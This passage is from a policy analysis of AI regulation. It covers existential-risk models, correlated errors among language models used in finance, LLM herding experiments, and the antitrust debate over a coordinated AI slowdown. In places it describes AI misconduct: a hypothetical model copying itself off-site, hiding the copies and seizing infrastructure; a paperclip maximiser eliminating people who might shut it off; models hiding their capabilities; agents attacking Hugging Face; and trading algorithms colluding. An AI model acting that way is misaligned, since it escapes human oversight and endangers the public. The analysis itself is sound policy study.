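The timetable is weak evidence of displacement, though it is good evidence that people facing automated decisions will wait longer for protection. The Commission said its proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements and the systems they cover would stay the same. That is true once the rules apply, but a duty that begins in December 2027 will not help a woman rejected by a biased hiring model early that year.

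Catastrophic risk and everyday harm could later compete directly for resources inside the AI Office. Under the amended Act, the Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If Google built a hiring tool on Gemini, for example, the Office would normally be responsible for both. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that the Office's additional tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could move from other work. Under the final law, the Office should have adequate resources, but the EU's budget process determines the amount. If an advanced model hacked several companies in 2028, managers might well take people off complaints about hiring tools to investigate it. The reverse could also happen if thousands of rejected applicants complained at once.

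### Whether protecting individuals makes catastrophe less likely

Vestager's claim would remain even if nobody had to choose between the two concerns. Whether it is right depends a lot on how a catastrophe would happen. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative one builds through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an unrecoverable collapse.

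In her example of the second kind, set in 2040, AI has spread so much false material that people can hardly have a rational public debate. Governments watch their citizens constantly, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven attack cuts off electricity on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash and riots begin. People no longer believe official information, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

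Everyday protections could help prevent a catastrophe, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose five things normally stop a long blackout from becoming a collapse: trusted news, working banks, courts that people respect, enough household savings, and governments that cooperate. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all five fail once in 100,000 such blackouts. If years of AI-related fraud, surveillance and job losses raise each chance to 50 percent, all five fail once in 32. Restoring two of them to 10 percent reduces that to once in 800. In reality the failures would not be independent, since a bank run can empty household savings, so the combined danger would probably be greater.

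This supports Vestager's argument, at least for harms that weaken something society needs in a crisis. A lender that explains its refusals and corrects its mistakes gives people some reason to trust banks and courts. But Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. Her scenario also includes biological weapons and attacks on power grids. Rules for advanced models may address those threats better than rules for mortgages would.

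Kasirzadeh illustrates the decisive kind of risk with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material, not because it hates them.

The problem with Vestager's argument is clearer in a more familiar setting. Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model that is much better than any person at hacking and planning. The model copies itself to computers outside the company, hides the copies and gains control of money and infrastructure faster than anyone can respond. This could happen even if every bank in the country treated its borrowers fairly. Duties about scoring loan applicants wouldn't apply to the model, because it never scored any. Secure computers, tests for deception and somebody with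 the authority to stop the experiment might help.

Vestager's defenders could argue that regulators learn from ordinary cases. Kasirzadeh gives this some support by tracing a line from early work on making AI decisions interpretable, which was about social harms, to current attempts to understand the internal workings of advanced models. But the skills overlap only partly. Comparing a credit model's results for men and women teaches an inspector little about how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

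The order in which governments address these harms also matters more if catastrophe could be sudden. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Spread evenly, that is about 1 percent a year. If he were right, governments that spent three years on individual harms before turning to advanced models would accept a risk of about 3 percent, some of which they might have prevented. Many people think his estimate is far too high, but an argument for waiting on those grounds depends on catastrophe being unlikely soon, rather than on work on mortgages being good preparation for it.

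One objection to the accumulative view, which Kasirzadeh considers, is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered. She also allows for a milder version of her claim, in which the result is catastrophic but not existential. That version is easier to believe, and a regulator would still have ample reason to act on it.

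Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, which she compares to the way financial regulators track systemic risk. She concedes that researchers still need ways to tell when a disruption has become critical. Her scenario shows how a gradual collapse could happen, but not how likely it is.

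Everyday harms from AI may also contribute to catastrophes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing and near-term AI could affect existential dangers that researchers had already identified from other sources. For instance, if chatbots filled the news with false reports during a nuclear crisis, they could contribute to a sudden disaster.

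People who worry about extinction often make a similar point in reply to critics. After a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Kasirzadeh's proposals are closer to this view than to a strict order of priorities. She wants many bodies to watch for accumulating harm in their own sectors, along with central oversight of advanced AI that includes international monitoring and emergency plans.

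Vestager told Axios that individual threats should come first, but in the same interview she said that the G7's code of conduct for AI needed to be "swiftly put in motion", with a common system for monitoring and evaluation. She doesn't seem to have wanted governments to finish dealing with individual threats, such as those involving mortgages, before they looked at advanced models.

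## Whether shared AI models make financial firms act alike

Researchers can partly check the claims behind Gensler's forecast of a crisis caused by a shared model. Financial firms would have to rely on the same models, or on different models that make the same mistakes. It also matters whether AI traders copy one another, as human traders sometimes do. Of these three possibilities, the evidence is strongest that different models make the same mistakes, though it comes mostly from exam questions rather than from banks.

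### Shared suppliers and shared decisions

The most detailed figures on suppliers come from the UK. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms treat their customers. The survey covered 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, and three quarters of the firms already used AI. The two regulators asked each firm to name its top three outside providers of models, data and cloud services. The three leading model providers made up 44 percent of all those named, up from 18 percent in 2022. The equivalent share rose from 25 to 33 percent for data and fell somewhat, to 73 percent, for cloud services.

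These percentages are shares of all the provider names that firms listed. If 100 firms each named three model providers, a share of 44 percent would mean that the top three made up 132 of the 300 names. Each would appear on 44 firms' lists on average, compared with 18 two years earlier. That is a big change, but the figure gives equal weight to a firm that uses a model to draft letters and one that uses it to approve loans.

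The rest of the survey suggests that in 2024 firms mostly used general-purpose models for minor tasks. These models accounted for 17 percent of all uses of AI, and firms rated only 12 percent of those uses as highly important, so highly important uses of general-purpose models made up about 2 percent of the total. The most popular technique was gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision trees. A bank can train this kind of model on its own customers' records. AI made decisions entirely by itself in 2 percent of uses.

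Firms have adopted AI more widely since then. Lagarde said in her Frankfurt speech that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, The Brussels Times reports. In a 2026 survey, however, only 5 percent of asset managers gave AI even partial authority over investment recommendations or trades. When the FSB proposed guidelines for financial firms' use of AI in 2026, TechCentral (2026) cited a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52 percent of financial-sector respondents reported active use of AI agents. More than half of those were only running pilots.

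These numbers are hard to combine. According to EconoTimes, the ECB's November 2026 paper cautions that survey results from different sources are not directly comparable because the definitions, populations and questions differ. None of the figures above shows how many loans or trades depend on the same model.

They also say more about shared suppliers than about shared decisions. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, an article in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) treat these as separate problems, with concentrated suppliers increasing operational risk and widespread use of AI increasing herding. Two banks that rent computers from the same company may run quite different credit models on them. If their models share the same error, banks may also turn down the same borrower without having any supplier in common.

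There is fairly good evidence that suppliers fail. CNA reports that the ECB found that about a fifth of cyber incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers. Evidence that banks rely on the same suppliers for their decisions is thinner. Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems* summarises a speech by Philip Lane of the ECB's Executive Board, who said that banks mostly develop their proprietary AI tools in-house and use specialised outside providers for work such as cybersecurity. This is somewhat reassuring about credit models, although a tool built in-house may still use another company's base model.

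### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If different models made different mistakes, a bank could reduce its risk of failing along with other banks by choosing an AI supplier that few of them use. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes do differ. They studied more than 350 models in total, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a set of CVs that they asked models to rate.

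Two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are right. So for the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
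| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance would predict, and so did 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

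This makes diversifying suppliers less useful, because a bank looking for a second supplier will usually want a good one. If every bank buys one of the best models, the banks will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be the same across banks.

The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because some of their agreement may be due to the questions. Some wrong answers are much more tempting than others, and people would often choose the same ones. If a question's official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly would be marked as making the same error. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so a larger share of their errors may come from questions like these.

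Why the models agree matters little to a bank, because a borrower can mislead everyone in the same way. A more important limitation is that the measure covers only questions both models got wrong. It does not show how often two models get the same question wrong, which must happen for banks to fail together.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, there would have been only about three such questions, even if each model had missed 80 percent of the total. On the 160 questions, the share of models that chose the most common wrong answer ranged from about the level expected by chance to 100 percent.

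The problem seems to persist in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question about Colombian law wrong, an average of 87 percent of them chose the same wrong answer. The majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent and each model had been right 80 percent of the time, the majority would have been right on more than 99 percent of questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a user could not have told which model was right.

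This weakens two safeguards a bank might rely on: taking the most common answer from several models, and having one model check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks an answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

They also simulated a job market, which is closer to lending than an exam is. Each employer used a model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview (0.75 to the 20th power). When each employer picked a language model at random, about 20 percent received none. Part of that gap is justified, because employers who judged people well would also agree that some were unsuitable. But the rest could include good applicants whom all the models ranked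 too low, and applying to a different employer would not help them. The same could happen to mortgage applicants.

All of these studies tested language models, but much of the AI that banks used in 2024 was smaller models. Those could vary more from bank to bank, because each bank trains them on data about different customers, or less, if the banks buy the same credit data. Kim and colleagues' results cannot show which is true.

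### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

The best-known trading experiment found less herding among AI models than among people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset. They replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Hansen and Lee are economists at the Federal Reserve, but the paper gives their own views.

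The asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70 percent of the time. Traders can also see what others have done. They say whether they would buy, sell or do nothing for each colour of signal, and the price changes after one of them trades.

The experiment has two main versions. In the first, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders never profit from ignoring their own signals. In the second, the price reacts too slowly because the dealer who sets it is unsure whether there has been any news. After several purchases, even a trader who has received bad news may then profit by following the crowd and buying.

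| Share of decisions | People | AI average |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1: following the crowd never pays** | | |
| Buys on good news and sells on bad | 45.7% | 61.0% |
| Makes the same trade whatever the news | 19.0% | 9.4% |
| Does so in the crowd's direction | about 5% | 0% |
| **Version 2: following the crowd sometimes pays** | | |
| Buys on good news and sells on bad | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Makes the same trade whatever the news | 12.0% | 0% |
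| Does so in the crowd's direction | about 6% | 0% |

The human figures for following the crowd are estimates, because the original study did not report them in this form. They are low because people often ignored their own news but usually did not follow the crowd when they did so. In the first version, people who ignored their news traded against the crowd, or when there was no clear crowd, nearly three times as often as they followed it. In the second version, they did each about equally often. The models could therefore improve on human herding by at most 5 or 6 points.

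The models avoided herding largely because they gave too little weight to other traders' decisions. In one round, four traders had bought, one had sold, and the price had reached 62. Claude 3.7 used only its own signal, valuing the asset at 70 after good news and 30 after bad, so it decided to buy in the first case and sell in the second. A trader who also considered the earlier trades would have valued the asset at 96 after good news and 83 after bad, and bought in both cases.

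This was a mistake that the models shared. In the second version, three of the four models bought on good news and sold on bad news every time. They made different trades only because they received different news. Hansen and Lee warn that if firms also use AI to interpret the news, traders may receive more similar signals, which would make markets move together more.

A profit-seeking firm also has a reason to change the models' behaviour. Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would be profitable, and the models then followed it in 47 percent of decisions in the second version. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The human traders had no such guidance, so the 47 percent is not comparable with the human figures. Hansen and Lee doubt that firms could easily give such detailed guidance in a real market.

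They then simulated longer markets from the behaviour they had observed. With the instructed models, the typical price came very close to the asset's true value, and got there faster than with people. But in a few simulations, the first signals were wrong and the traders followed one another in the wrong direction. In the worst case, the price of an asset that could only be worth 0 or 100 was wrong by almost 100. A supervisor who looked only at the typical market would have thought the instructed models were an improvement.

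### Trading programs that coordinate

Other kinds of AI trader have learned to act together. In the 2025 version of their paper, Hansen and Lee describe simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which algorithms that learned to trade by trial and error coordinated to earn more than they could have by competing. The Brussels Times reports that Lagarde has also cited research in which trading programs learned to collude without communicating.

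Collusion differs from herding, in which traders copy others without any joint strategy. But both make firms' trades depend on one another, even if each firm has its own model. The two experiments may have had different results largely because the colluding algorithms had been trained to make a profit, while the language models had not been trained to make money in Hansen and Lee's market.

Two papers from April 2026 are also less reassuring than Hansen and Lee about language models. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) put the models in a simulated asset market. Like many human investors, they tended to sell investments that had gained and keep those that had lost, and they expected recent price movements to continue. They also acted on their expectations very consistently. A trader who buys because prices have risen can help inflate a bubble without knowing what any other trader has done, so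 models that trade this way could pass Hansen and Lee's test and still destabilise a market.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) found that markets of language-model traders could behave in many different ways, and that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form. Models trying to maximise their earnings could use sophisticated methods and still make prices more volatile. If small differences in set-up can change how these markets behave, a single reassuring experiment is weak evidence of what a bank's own trading system will do.

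### Why calm markets can be misleading

These results are compatible, because traders can act alike without copying one another. Suppose 100 funds use the same model, and each gives it research from its own analysts. On an ordinary day, 60 funds have good news about a company and 40 have bad news, so 60 buy and 40 sell. Human traders might have copied the first few purchases. In this market the shared model makes herding less likely, as Hansen and Lee found.

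Then an exchange changes the format of its data, and the model misclassifies a routine announcement as a bankruptcy. All 100 funds try to sell. None of them has copied another, and a herding test run the day before would have found nothing wrong.

In a small example of this, Hansen and Lee changed the colours so that red meant good news and green bad news, and told the models about the change. The share of decisions that correctly followed the news fell from 98.5 percent with the usual colour meanings to 50.8 percent. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, buying on bad news and selling on good. Nova Pro still traded correctly most of the time, and Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, hardly changed its behaviour.

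If every trader in that market had used Claude 3.5, all of them would have been wrong at once, even though the model had seemed sensible with white and blue signals. A mixture of the four models would have limited the damage. This supports Gensler's worry about a single dominant model, but it also shows that different models can fail differently, despite what Kim and colleagues' results might suggest. Claude 3.7's better result suggests that progress may remove this particular weakness. However, all four models are now well behind the best available, and nobody can be sure what unusual inputs would confuse their successors.

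### What supervisors would have to measure

Supervisors ask banks more about their suppliers than about the decisions they make using AI. The Business Times' *ECB steps up scrutiny of European banks’ AI industry exposure* reports that the ECB has been running workshops to find out how banks use generative AI, and that authorities ask banks what they would do if a cloud provider suddenly became unavailable. That question helps them prepare for an outage, but it would not reveal that several banks were about to make the same bad loans.

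To find out whether shared models make firms act alike, supervisors would first need to know which base model each important system uses and how much lending or trading depends on it. Many firms could not tell them. In the Bank of England survey, 46 percent of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because some of it came from outside suppliers. Firms also expected the risk from "hidden" models, which are built into other products, to be among the fastest growing.

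A register of models would still not show whether firms will act alike, because different models can make the same mistakes and the same model can give different answers to different instructions. The most useful measurement would compare the firms' decisions directly. A supervisor could have 20 banks run the same set of past loan applications, for which it already knows who repaid, through their current systems. It could add unusual cases, such as borrowers whose incomes collapsed in a pandemic, or files with missing or oddly formatted data.

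Suppose each bank wrongly approves 5 percent of ordinary loan applications and 15 percent of unusual ones. If the errors were independent, any two banks would both wrongly approve about 2 percent of the unusual applications. If they both wrongly approved 12 percent instead, most of their errors would be shared. The supervisor would also have to test the banks' older models and human loan officers on the same applications, because some applications would mislead any lender, with or without AI. The case against AI would be strong only if the errors overlapped clearly more with AI than with the older methods, especially in unusual cases and in systems that control a lot of money.

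Trading would need a different test, because each sale changes the price that the next trader sees. Supervisors could connect firms' actual trading systems to a simulated market, introduce a shock and measure how many firms tried to sell at the same time. The Bank of England's current simulations of herding may provide part of this test, and Hansen and Lee also suggest stress tests designed for AI. Supervisors would have to repeat the test often, because one overnight update from a supplier can change the model that 20 firms use.

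## Whether competition makes AI safer or more dangerous

In September 2026, Teresa Ribera claimed that competition reduces the risks of AI. Five days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued for something close to the opposite, that the leading developers should slow down together. Competition law usually forbids rivals to agree on how fast they will develop their products, so he asked the US government for permission to discuss a slowdown. If he is right about the danger, a law meant to protect consumers may be preventing companies from taking a precaution that would protect everyone. But a pact among the largest developers would remove one of the few pressures that keep them careful if Ribera is right.

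### How rivalry could make companies less careful

The first company to reach a new level of capability may win the customers, the investors and the best engineers. A company therefore risks more by testing for an extra month when a rival is close behind. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a mathematical model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In the model, firms compete to be first to develop AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed, so the technology arrives sooner and a harmful outcome becomes more likely.

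This happens because a firm that cuts testing keeps the benefit of the time saved but shares the extra danger with everyone else. The three researchers also found that firms may keep racing after the expected value of winning turns negative. Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer if a catastrophe happened, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This might help explain why some executives warn the public about AI while they continue to build it.

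The model assumes that resources spent on speed cannot also improve safety. In practice the two overlap somewhat, since few businesses will give an AI agent access to their accounts if it ignores instructions. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training without waiting for its rivals to pause theirs. But that pause followed an accident, and the racing argument is mostly about precautions a company has to take before anything goes wrong.

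### When a firm would slow down only if its rival did

A two-firm example with invented numbers shows what an agreement could achieve. Suppose the firm that finishes first wins a prize worth 100. If both race or both slow down, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 80 percent chance. Both firms would suffer the same loss from a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. A firm's payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of a catastrophe times that loss.

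| What firms A and B do | Chance of catastrophe | A's payoff if a catastrophe costs it 100 | If it costs 240 | If it costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 5% | 45 | 38 | 30 |
| A races, B slows down | 20% | 60 | 32 | 0 |
| A slows down, B races | 20% | 0 | −28 | −60 |
| Both race | 30% | 20 | −22 | −70 |

If firm A would lose 100 in a catastrophe, it does better by racing, whatever firm B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 20, although each would get 45 if both slowed down. Talking would achieve little because each firm would gain by breaking its promise. They would need a contract with penalties, or a law.

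At a cost of 240, A prefers to slow down if B does (38 against 32) but prefers to race if B races (−22 against −28). The same holds for any cost between 200 and 300 in this example. If each firm expects the other to race, both will race, even though each then expects a loss, as in Dziuda's explanation. Neither would want to break an agreement to slow down if the other kept to it, but they lack reliable evidence that the other is doing so. At a cost of 400, each firm slows down whatever its rival does, so they don't need an agreement.

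A firm might get the evidence it needs without an agreement. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that if one firm can convincingly commit to slower, safer development, its competitors should slow down too. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators continuous access to its work could make such a commitment easier to believe.

Firms may disagree about how much they would lose in a catastrophe, though, and one firm that thinks its loss would be small is enough to restart the race. If B thinks it would lose only 100, it will race, and A will then race too, even if A thinks it would lose 240.

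### How rivalry could make AI safer

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he argues that several competing developers of closed models are much less risky than one, and that open models further reduce the danger of monopoly. He also argues that wide access lets people use AI to defend their own websites. He would like developers to use one another's systems to check each other's work. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something like this in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models.

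An agreement among the leading developers could weaken these checks. If none of them may release a better model before an agreed date, a customer who dislikes one company's product has less reason to move to another, and each company has less reason to improve. Executives who meet to compare release plans may also find it easy to discuss prices. And if the developers all adopt the same safety test and it misses a danger, every model will have the same flaw. This would be a monoculture in safety testing, much like the one Gensler feared in finance.

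Safety requirements can also keep newcomers out, depending on their terms. A certificate that costs $50 million per model would be a small expense for Google but would ruin a thirty-person company. A limit on training compute might instead help smaller companies catch up by holding back the leaders.

The two arguments also apply to different dangers. If one company's model is unfair, overpriced or unavailable, customers are better off with nine other companies to choose from. But if each company independently had a 1 percent chance a year of irreversibly losing control of a model, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 3 percent a year with three companies and nearly 10 percent with ten. The other companies' good models might not help much if that happened. However, if a single company without rivals became careless and its own risk rose to 10 percent a year, the overall risk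 would be about the same as with ten careful companies.

Naam said he would reconsider his position if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about what models could do, which officials can't settle by studying markets.

### Amodei's request and the replies

Amodei made his request in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. The essay proposes three steps, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The first is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, much as American bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic promised to do this on its own. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, it would have to pass specified safety checks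 before its developer went further. Companies might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. The third is to extend coordination to countries that are not democracies and verify it through inspections.

Only the second step raises an immediate problem for competition law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but would not have to take part in the companies' discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported the essay the same day, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

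Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, answered three days later that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that established companies might want rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, and permission to coordinate with each other. This is a fair suspicion of any large company that asks for regulation, but it applies less well to the waiver Amodei had described, which covers only conversations about safety. However, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to let them coordinate a slowdown.

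Two former enforcers who had worried much more than Ferguson about the power of AI companies agreed with him about the exemption. Khan repeated that AI has no exemption from existing law. Jonathan Kanter, her former counterpart at the Justice Department, said that companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine collaboration on safety and security needed no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks instead.

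Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, was more encouraging. He also thought existing law was sufficient, but said that anyone at a leading AI company who brought the department a concern "would get a meeting". According to Mondaq, the department was considering new guidance. Woodward's view may not last, because he was overseeing the Antitrust Division while it had no permanent head. The previous head left in February, and President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

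Before Amodei's essay, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in that year's defence policy legislation, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But by mid-October Congress had still passed no federal AI law. That month Anthropic was promoting a different solution, a draft bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that evades control, and threaten harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53.

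Such a law could stop a dangerous release without any agreement between competitors, and would apply even to sceptical companies. But it would not slow the whole industry to let safety research catch up, because a judge could act only against a particular model that posed an imminent danger. One legal expert considered the proposal weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

### What American law allows

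Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. These are mainly agreements that fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output for no purpose except to reduce competition. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

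Holland & Knight note that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output, which can cover the quality or pace of production as well as the number of units sold. They think companies that jointly fund safety research but each set their own timetable would be in a much better position than companies that agree to slow down.

An agreement between competitors may break US antitrust law even if it is meant to protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers for poor defendants who had jointly refused new cases until the city of Washington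 paid them more, even though they said higher pay would improve representation. Neither case involved a danger comparable to an engineered epidemic, but a court would probably have to read these precedents loosely to accept preventing a catastrophe as a defence.

Several forms of cooperation between companies carry less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered defensive measures and technical information, such as patterns that help a company recognise an attack, but not prices, output or business plans. By analogy, one AI developer could warn the others that a certain kind of request makes models explain how to produce a toxin. The statement gives much less reassurance to companies that want to discuss when to release their next models.

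A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. In 2000 the department used one to clear an electricity-industry plan for sharing information about cyber threats. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter makes a federal case unlikely, but the department can change its mind, and the letter does not bind states or private plaintiffs. According to Mondaq, courts may still find such guidance persuasive.

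The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the authorities, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. But the Act generally does not cover agreements that restrict the participants' other research, which a slowdown would more or less do. It protects organisations that set standards too, but not the companies that take part in them.

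Miller, a lawyer in private practice, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that such routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) similarly opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One objected to letting officials trade competition for safety, because they might later have to accept other social goals as excuses for reducing competition. Another thought developers had already shown that their incentives did not favour safety, and preferred regulation in advance.

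### Which agreements would probably be lawful

A court would look closely at the details, so this classification is only approximate:

| What the companies agree to do | Likely position in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell one another about a flaw that lets users get around safeguards | Likely lawful | It closely resembles the information that the 2014 statement covers |
| Develop a common safety test, with each company free to decide what to do about the results | Likely lawful if newcomers can use the test too | It need not restrict what anyone sells |
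| Release no model that fails the common test | Doubtful | It restricts releases, but perhaps only of dangerous models |
| Release no new model before 1 June | Likely unlawful | Rivals stop competing on timing, even if a model is safe |
| Cap the compute that each company uses for training | Likely unlawful | It limits an essential input, and so how good the products can be |

In the doubtful case, a lot depends on who designs the test. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard and won by 394 to 390, but a maker of plastic conduit later won an antitrust case against one of them. A few AI developers could similarly write a test that their own models pass easily and open models fail. Using independent experts, publishing the reasons for decisions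 and allowing appeals would make this less likely.

A waiver would matter most for the last two rows. The companies could also avoid the antitrust problem by jointly asking Congress to impose the compute cap, since American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. The cap would probably be unlawful as a private agreement, but if Congress enacted it, it would bind everyone in the country, including companies that had refused to join.

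### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers one dollar each, nobody would sue alone, but together they could seek $10 million, which US law would triple if they won.

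The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements, so he objects partly to who makes the decision.

The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement may be weak. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The remark could suggest that the companies intended to go ahead with a slowdown regardless of the law, but Altman might have meant steps that OpenAI could take alone. American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and similar behavior or praise for the same idea is usually not enough. A promise to admit outside evaluators also does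 not by itself restrict output.

In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI had tried to leave the case and move the claims against it to private arbitration, and that the plaintiffs opposed this. By 16 November, the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI leave the case, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That procedural decision did not settle whether the companies had made an agreement or broken the law.

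Even if the plaintiffs lose, a cautious company lawyer might now advise against publicly promising to slow down in step with rivals. The firms in the middle column of the payoff table need such promises from each other. New Justice Department guidance would help only partly, because private plaintiffs could still sue. The compliance guidance the department published on 3 December did not cover antitrust, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

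### The European position

EU competition law expressly forbids agreements that limit production, investment or technical development. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, therefore says that companies seeking a waiver in Europe have "nobody to ask". This is slightly too strong, because the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions and can decide on its own initiative, in the public interest, that the prohibition does not apply.

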